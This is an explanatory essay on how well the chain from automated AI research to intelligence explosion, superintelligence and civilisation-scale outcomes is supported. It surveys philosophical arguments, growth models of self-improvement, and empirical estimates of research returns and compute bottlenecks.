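# From recursive self-improvement to superintelligence and very large outcomes: how well supported the chain is, and how to express the uncertainty

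## The four steps from automated AI research to very large outcomes

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. People may continue to do much of the work, and the process may slow to a stop. In the stronger case of an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Many forecasts go from self-improvement to an explosion, and then to machines that far exceed human ability and transform the world. Such a forecast is a chain of separate claims, each supported by a different kind of evidence, and a person can accept the early claims while doubting the later ones.

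### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good gave the most widely quoted version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

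The argument has four steps. Somebody has to build the first machine. Its abilities have to include designing machines, each design has to improve on the last by enough to matter, and the results have to reach the world outside the laboratory.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pulled some of these joints apart and wrote the argument as premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
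2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence: a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, but he qualifies every line of the argument with a time ("before long" for AI, "soon after" for the later stages) and the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely. A forecaster can't set defeaters aside as a philosopher may. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want governments to consider limits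 on how far AI capabilities may rise in a given period. If there is a real chance that such limits will be adopted, the forecast should be lower, even if the premises are sound.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether gains stay proportionate greatly affects the total. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, a possibility Chalmers raises, the improvements never stop but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

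Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that Chalmers expects next. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is largely one comparison: Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, cannot show that growth continues over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. I think most readers would agree that this reply defeats that piece of evidence. Data and growth equations are still needed to settle whether returns shrink fast enough to stall the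 process.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not depend on a single property called intelligence. If any one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, that ability will grow explosively. Other abilities will follow only if they correlate with it, or with the skill of building systems that have them, and Chalmers regards the extent of that correlation as an open question. The question now matters in practice because a system that excels at AI research need not excel at everything else.

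### The four steps, and Williams's three claims

Present-day forecasts add a starting point inside AI companies and an ending in the world at large. With those additions the chain has four steps:

1. AI automates AI research and greatly speeds it up.
2. General intelligence (often "AGI") arrives: AI about as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.
3. Superintelligence arrives: AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
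4. Very large outcomes follow. These are effects on the scale of civilisation, such as economic growth without precedent, a century of technology in a decade, human extinction or permanent loss of control.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams finds much the same chain among people who work on AI and AI safety, and summarizes it in three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. This version doesn't list general intelligence as a separate step, because progress passes through it on the way to superintelligence.

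Williams leans towards the sceptics, but separates the direction of each claim from its speed and scale. Williams thinks the sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and weaker, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect. The strongest of these arguments do not contradict the direction of the claims.

Williams cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. This is evidence for the direction of the first claim, but not for its scale. Fitting two years of progress into two months would require a twelvefold pace, and doubling the pace would only reduce the two years to one.

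The distinction has a limit, because "very large" is itself a claim about scale. If AI raises economic growth by half a percentage point, the believers would be right about the direction of the effect, but the fourth step would still be false.

### The chain rule

Probability theory has a formula for the chance that all the steps happen:

P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1,2) × P(4|1,2,3)

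The vertical bar means "given that", so P(2|1) is the conditional probability of general intelligence given that AI has automated and greatly sped up AI research. P(4|1,2,3) is the probability of very large outcomes given that the first three steps have all happened.

Suppose someone wants to hear a concert in another town tonight. They have an 80% chance of leaving work by five. If they do, they have a 90% chance of catching the train. If they catch it, they have a 70% chance of arriving on time, and if they arrive on time, there is a 50% chance that the box office still has a seat. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of hearing the concert. They will probably miss it, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

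Because of the words "given that", the 90% applies only to days when the traveller leaves by five. If leaving late always means missing the train, the traveller catches it on 72% of all days. Using 72% in the formula instead of 90% would count the late days twice.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the science writer Michael Nielsen multiplied the probabilities for a three-event chain that the novelist Vernor Vinge proposed in 1993: human-level machines within 100 years, rapid self-improvement to far beyond human level, and a transformed world. Nielsen argued that a reasonable person could put each of the first two probabilities anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the third from 0.2 to 0.9. In Nielsen's view, more extreme probabilities would require an insight into minds and machines that nobody had. The products run from 0.2% to just over 70%, so two people who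 stay within those bounds can differ by a factor of more than 350. The bounds are Nielsen's judgements, and the result depends heavily on them, but the exercise shows how smaller disagreements at each step multiply into a much larger one.

### Other orders and other routes

Nielsen assumed that each event needs the one before it, which makes the product equal to the probability of the transformed world. Some of the four steps, however, could happen without the one before.

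General intelligence could arrive without self-improvement, because human researchers with more hardware might build it themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, multiplies three yearly trends: about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more investment and 3 times better algorithms. The result is roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute (hardware adjusted for better algorithms), and all three trends took hold before AI did much AI research. Recursive improvement is also only one of four pathways the report describes from general intelligence to superintelligence. The others are plain scaling, a new paradigm in AI, and large collectives of AI systems, and several could operate at once. Self-improvement could also start before general intelligence arrives. Chalmers noted that a system well below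 human level could in principle begin the process if it were good enough at improving itself.

Large effects could also come without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". It requires the trend to continue, but no further breakthrough at the frontier. Good (1962) made a similar point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines useful for little beyond storing and retrieving information, translating, and other work that requires modest intelligence. He expected even those machines to transform scientific research and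 trade.

Conversely, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Chan and colleagues concede this, although they take an intelligence explosion very seriously.

The chain rule still holds for any events in any order, so long as each probability is conditional on the events already listed. But the product is the chance that all four things happen. The chance of very large outcomes by any route is at least as high and may be a good deal higher, just as the traveller might also get to the concert with a lift from a colleague.

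### Dates and definitions

Evidence can refute the claim that AI will exceed human intelligence by 2030 without affecting the claim that it will do so some day. Setting a later deadline can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after", within decades. In 2010, Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. A reader can therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still reject the "few years" in the claims that Williams describes.

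Most of the dates that early forecasters gave were too early. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in his 1965 paper he expected the machine before 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that a singularity would happen by 2021, and later disowned the estimate. Other forecasters have been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, as Williams recounts, forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025, and because the forecast had a date and a clear threshold, anyone could see who had been wrong.

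A forecast for any step in the chain should state a time interval, because a probability without an interval doesn't refer to a definite event. For example, the probability of reaching superintelligence may be small within one year of general intelligence but large within thirty.

Differing thresholds for superintelligence cause as much trouble. Chalmers defines it as intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, while Genewein and colleagues require a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary too. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances happening in months or less. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as a process in which each round of improvement is faster and better than the last, resulting in exponential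 growth in capabilities. But exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing by 2% a year would be growing exponentially, yet would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

### Which steps have measurements behind them

A step is well supported when people have measured the thing itself, at roughly the scale in the forecast. Indirect evidence, such as a trend or a model fitted to past data, is weaker because it applies to the step only if some further assumption holds. Argument alone is weaker still, though the argument may be good.

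Automated AI research has the most direct measurements. For example, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. It is less clear whether automation sets off a lasting acceleration. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and they have no direct evidence on whether the months needed for a large training run would slow it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fitted a model to recent trends and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the simulations.

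Researchers can measure only parts of general intelligence. They have good tests of software work and mathematics but much more limited tests of many other jobs, so judging whether AI can do "nearly all cognitive work" involves some extrapolation.

The only direct evidence for superintelligence comes from narrow fields. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. The case for general superintelligence still rests on extrapolation and on the kind of reasoning that Good and Chalmers began.

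Nobody can yet measure superintelligence's effects on the world. The nearest evidence comes from earlier technologies and economic models, and a forecaster who uses it has to make a case for whether superintelligence would spread as slowly as electricity did.

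## What mathematical models of self-improvement show

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about whether the gains from self-improvement shrink fast enough to stall it. Growth equations reduce much of that dispute to two numbers: how much adding researchers speeds up research, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general.

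### The standard model

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The behaviour of the model depends on the two Greek exponents:

- λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
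- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. It can stay constant only if the workforce keeps growing, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 1.2, A doubles twelve times for every ten times the workforce doubles.

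Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent 1+λ−β is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A now also doubles the research labour, which produces r further doublings of A. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls.

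In this model, progress can accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find (β is always above zero). Sceptics therefore can't rule out acceleration just by showing that this is happening. The process stalls only if the difficulty rises faster than the new labour can overcome it.

Papers define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 in both conventions, so it is easy to miss the difference. With λ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, the usual r is 1.9 and Ord's is 1.45.

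Suppose that A is tripling every year at the moment when AI takes over the research. That is a continuous growth rate, g, of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If λ is greater than β, the solution of the equation has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite, and the time until then is 1/((λ−β)g). With β = 0.5, the results for different values of λ are:

| λ | r = λ/β | Growth in A after one year | Growth in A after five years | Time to asymptote |
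|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8-fold | about 80-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3-fold | 243-fold | none |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2-fold | about 2,900-fold | about 9 years |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 4.6-fold | past the asymptote | about 2 years |

A can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes a little over seven months and each later one takes 7% less time than the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into nine years. At r = 1.9, each doubling takes 27% less time than the previous one.

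Knowing that r exceeds 1 is therefore little help in predicting speed. Even the exact value of r doesn't determine the date of the asymptote, which depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but the asymptote is about 18 years away. Growth can also be large when r is below 1. In the first row, the process is fading, but A still rises about 80-fold in five years. After one year, the rows for 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart, although their long-run paths differ.

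Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Something the model omits, such as a limit on how good software can get, will slow growth before that happens. Exponential growth likewise often describes the early part of an S-shaped curve very well but fails to describe the later part. An asymptote nine years away is best read as an upper limit on how long the model could stay accurate.

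### Linked loops in software, hardware and the economy

The standard model has one route by which better software speeds up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for systems with many routes. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, where the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. If the strengths of all the routes from A to Ȧ add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or purchased chips.

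In the standard model, the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones in two ways. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1−β. The stock also raises the number of automated researchers in equal proportion, and those researchers speed up progress with an elasticity of λ. The total elasticity is 1+λ−β.

Cunningham and colleagues use this to correct Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Full automation doesn't guarantee a total above 1, and a total above 1 might not last, because elasticities can change as the system grows. For instance, if experiments need chips that better software can't replace, extra capability will help research less and less, and the acceleration may be brief.

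Under the same rule, extra feedback loops can make explosive growth easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that improve one another, as software and hardware do, and an economy in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, so software alone need not pass the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that every 1% rise in software efficiency, A, also raises compute by 0.25%, through better chip designs and higher revenue. Research labour then rises by 1.25%, and the software loop needs an r of only 0.8.

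In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if further tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition. At least part of the hardware loop is also slow. Ord cites the design of a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method as a loop that takes decades. Improvements within six years would probably have to come from software and from better chips made with existing methods.

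### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the standard model, all growth that outpaces an exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a product of the equation's form, in which A appears only as a power. Consider instead:

Ȧ = A log A

Here doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Whether A reaches infinity by some date depends on whether the times taken by each small gain add up to a finite total. For Ȧ = A², the total from A = 1 to infinity is one unit of time. For Ȧ = A log A, the total is infinite, so A is finite at every date. If it starts at 10, it is about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three.

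Ord suggests that this equation would apply if each automated researcher learned a little from the others, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. But he concedes that a little duplicated work, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, could easily break this pattern. Without other support, the possibility would deserve only a brief mention.

Much stronger support comes from what Ord calls the *generation time*, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. The standard equation treats feedback as instant and continuous, but in practice people or machines have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. If each round takes a fixed time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains per round.

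An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gain per round. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and even a small fixed gain per round makes A reach infinity within that time.

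Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months and each later one takes a month. Speed then never becomes infinite, but after the first five doublings it still increases about 4,000-fold every year.

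Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short each round of improvement can get. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but such short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better ways to train a model from scratch take months to produce results. Ord therefore thinks the most plausible course is faster-than-exponential growth while the rounds get shorter, then very fast exponential growth once they can't, and finally a plateau.

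Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result from a continuous equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They assume that improvements help research only after a fixed delay, and prove that any such delay removes the asymptote. With a three-month delay and r of about 1.39, the logarithm of A still doubles roughly every six months, which is far faster than exponential growth.

These results weaken the case for a literal singularity, but they weaken the case for an intelligence explosion much less, because an explosion does not require an asymptote. Ord points out that if self-improvement made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of advances.

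### More copies and better researchers

In the standard model, A determines how many automated researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that a model of an *intelligence* explosion is still missing. Ord treats the standard model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably combine this with running more copies. But the bound holds only if the extra copies are useful, and there are two separate reasons to doubt that they would be.

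*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Phil Trammell (2026), starts from the fact that some work has to be done in sequence. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. In the standard model, by contrast, a large enough number of researchers can achieve any speed, even when a λ below 1 makes extra researchers less useful.

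Trammell adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once without repeating each other. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The speed of research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continuing acceleration.

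So in Trammell's model with fixed outside inputs, r > 1 is necessary but not sufficient. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and notes that AI researchers might also become more intelligent or more varied in their thinking. Copies of a current model share the same biases, which limits what a large team of them can add. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Few people have studied this, although it could decide whether automated research leads to an explosion.

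Tadepalli, whose simulations the previous section mentioned, has a different objection. In the standard model a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli replaces the single pool of labour with a range of research tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

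efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Here a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The symbol σ measures how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1. If η is 1, the first expression is the ordinary r, so Tadepalli in effect adds a second condition to the standard one.

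Efficiency alone fails because the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited compute. If no task can make up for another, research can go at most ten times as fast as human researchers could manage alone. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times as fast. There is a limit in both cases, but its size depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well.

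Greater capability alone is not enough. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. The number of automated researchers stays fixed, so they can't maintain the pace of progress as new ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli's model also doesn't assume full automation, a premise that many sceptics attack. In the model, AI never automates the last research task, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Showing that people will always have something to do in AI research is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

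The simulations drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, which suggests that researchers should measure efficiency first.

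### Random breakthroughs and early warning

The models described so far give a single date for any set of inputs. Li and colleagues instead let improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by some amount, and the better the software already is, the sooner the next one is likely to come. An explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the model gives a probability distribution over dates, whose width depends on the size of the improvements.

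As an illustration, Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 contradicts the usual assumption that extra researchers get in each other's way. A initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Without randomness, it would become infinite after 16.65 months.

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed things up if progress were accelerating. The observer has to choose between the two possibilities with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table gives all times in months:

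| Size of each improvement | Middle 90% of explosion dates | Improvements needed to decide | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer who spots the acceleration still has most of the expected time left if progress consists of many small steps, but almost too little time to act if it comes in rare leaps. A real observer would do worse, because people outside a company, and often those inside it, see papers, experiments and product releases rather than a clean list of effective ideas. The weak point of the exercise is the size of an improvement, which Li and colleagues acknowledge has no direct counterpart in real data. They present the dates as illustrations of their theorems,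 not forecasts.

Waiting does not make the forecast sharper in relative terms either, because even for someone who knows every parameter, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. For a forecaster who is also unsure of r, values barely above 1 put the explosion extremely far off. Li and colleagues show that if such values have any real weight, the average wait is infinite, although an explosion is certain whenever r is above 1. The average date of arrival can therefore be a meaningless summary of a sensible forecast, but the median remains usable. With one plausible spread of values for r, and on condition that r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months and there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years.

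### What the equations leave open

Each of these results is conditional. Progress will accelerate if AI can do the research, if its copies can work together productively, and if r stays above 1 while the rounds of improvement get shorter. Mathematics can show that acceleration follows from these conditions, and it can expose a missing condition, as Trammell and Tadepalli have done. Whether the conditions hold depends on computers, companies and how hard new ideas are to find.

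Measurements can't completely settle whether growth has an asymptote because, as Ord points out, the answer depends on how A behaves all the way up, and people can measure only the levels already reached. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but later changes could reverse either conclusion. A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee an asymptote either. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard model would imply a coming asymptote, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, there would never be one.

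The models' implications also depend heavily on what A stands for. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress, is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a 50% chance of success. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It could still be worse than people at learning new skills or having original ideas. Cunningham and colleagues return to Chalmers's open question about how far abilities rise together. They note that the narrow abilities that improve AI software could accelerate while the broad ones that matter to the economy did not.

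The oldest warning about such models dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues recount that the curve rose to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper's publication and then fell, and nobody could have predicted this from the curve.

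## What past research data say about diminishing returns and computing limits

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, an economist can estimate r, the returns to research effort, by dividing the number of times efficiency has doubled by the number of times effort has doubled. But nobody has a good record of how either has grown in AI.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by earlier estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are much wider, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies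 entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

A count of papers is a crude measure of research effort. For example, modern language models use residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network that owe a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers alone would miss that research, but adding every vision paper would include many that never helped language models. Research results are just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they assumed a constant rate of progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

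Published growth rates also differ. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.4 using the lowest estimate and about 2.1 using the highest.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using company records instead of papers. They estimate that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and software efficiency threefold. If compute takes two-thirds of the research budget, total effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96. Both measures of effort are reasonable, but they put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

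Chan and colleagues explain why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The data come from years of rapid growth in compute, and some software improvements only work at large scale, so some of the progress attributed to research may be due to more compute. That would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that companies make after the initial training, which would make the estimates too low. A more basic problem is that the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of *running* a model, while existing estimates of r use the cost of *training* one. Nobody knows whether the two would give similar values of r.

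Even a perfect estimate would describe conditions very different from those in the forecast. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The United States took seven decades to increase its number of researchers a hundredfold, but Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years.

### The calculation behind a tenfold pace

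Chan and colleagues nevertheless use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. They average the central values from the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency would then raise the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

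This result holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It is also very sensitive to the gap between λ and β. With λ at 1.10 and β at 1.00, r would still be above 1, but the same calculation gives about five years instead of a year and a half. Software would have to become ten billion times as efficient in that time, compared with roughly 370 times in Chan and colleagues' case, and it could easily reach a physical limit first.

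### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI companies test ideas by training models. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers have to share the computing budget once used by the thousand people they replaced. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with an example in which 1% more experimental compute raises research effort by two-thirds of 1%, and 1% more labour raises it by one-third of 1%. If only labour grows, r is a third of its former value, so 1.2 becomes 0.4 and 1.9 becomes 0.63.

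That calculation takes for granted how easily one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. Labour substitutes for compute if researchers who are short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The two are complements if every good idea still has to wait for its turn on the machines. Economists express the difference as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

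- If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a large enough automated workforce can keep raising the pace on fixed hardware. Whether progress accelerates then depends on r, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but with a penalty like the one Ho and Whitfill calculated.
- If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and research effort hits a ceiling set by compute. Progress can then explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

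We can estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per employee. That is four times as much if σ is 2, and the same amount if σ is 0, because the company then needs people and chips in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

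They then analysed these data in two ways. The first treats raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second treats near-frontier experiments as the input, meaning tests whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. Here the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

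Whitfill and Wu repeated both analyses with different data and methods:

| Estimate of σ | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call all the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so the case for substitutes depends partly on how one prices chips. There is also a statistical argument against the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should have left σ roughly unchanged, but σ fell sharply.

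The frontier version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant by assumption, although it is one of the two inputs under study. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A different ratio would not distort the estimate if it had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

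Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments still predict what works in the largest training runs as those runs grow. If tests of a fixed, modest size stay informative, researchers can run more of them as compute gets cheaper, which favors the raw-compute version. If a useful test always has to be, say, a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the frontier version is closer. Learning from runs a thousandth of the size gives a company a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller fractions of a frontier run.

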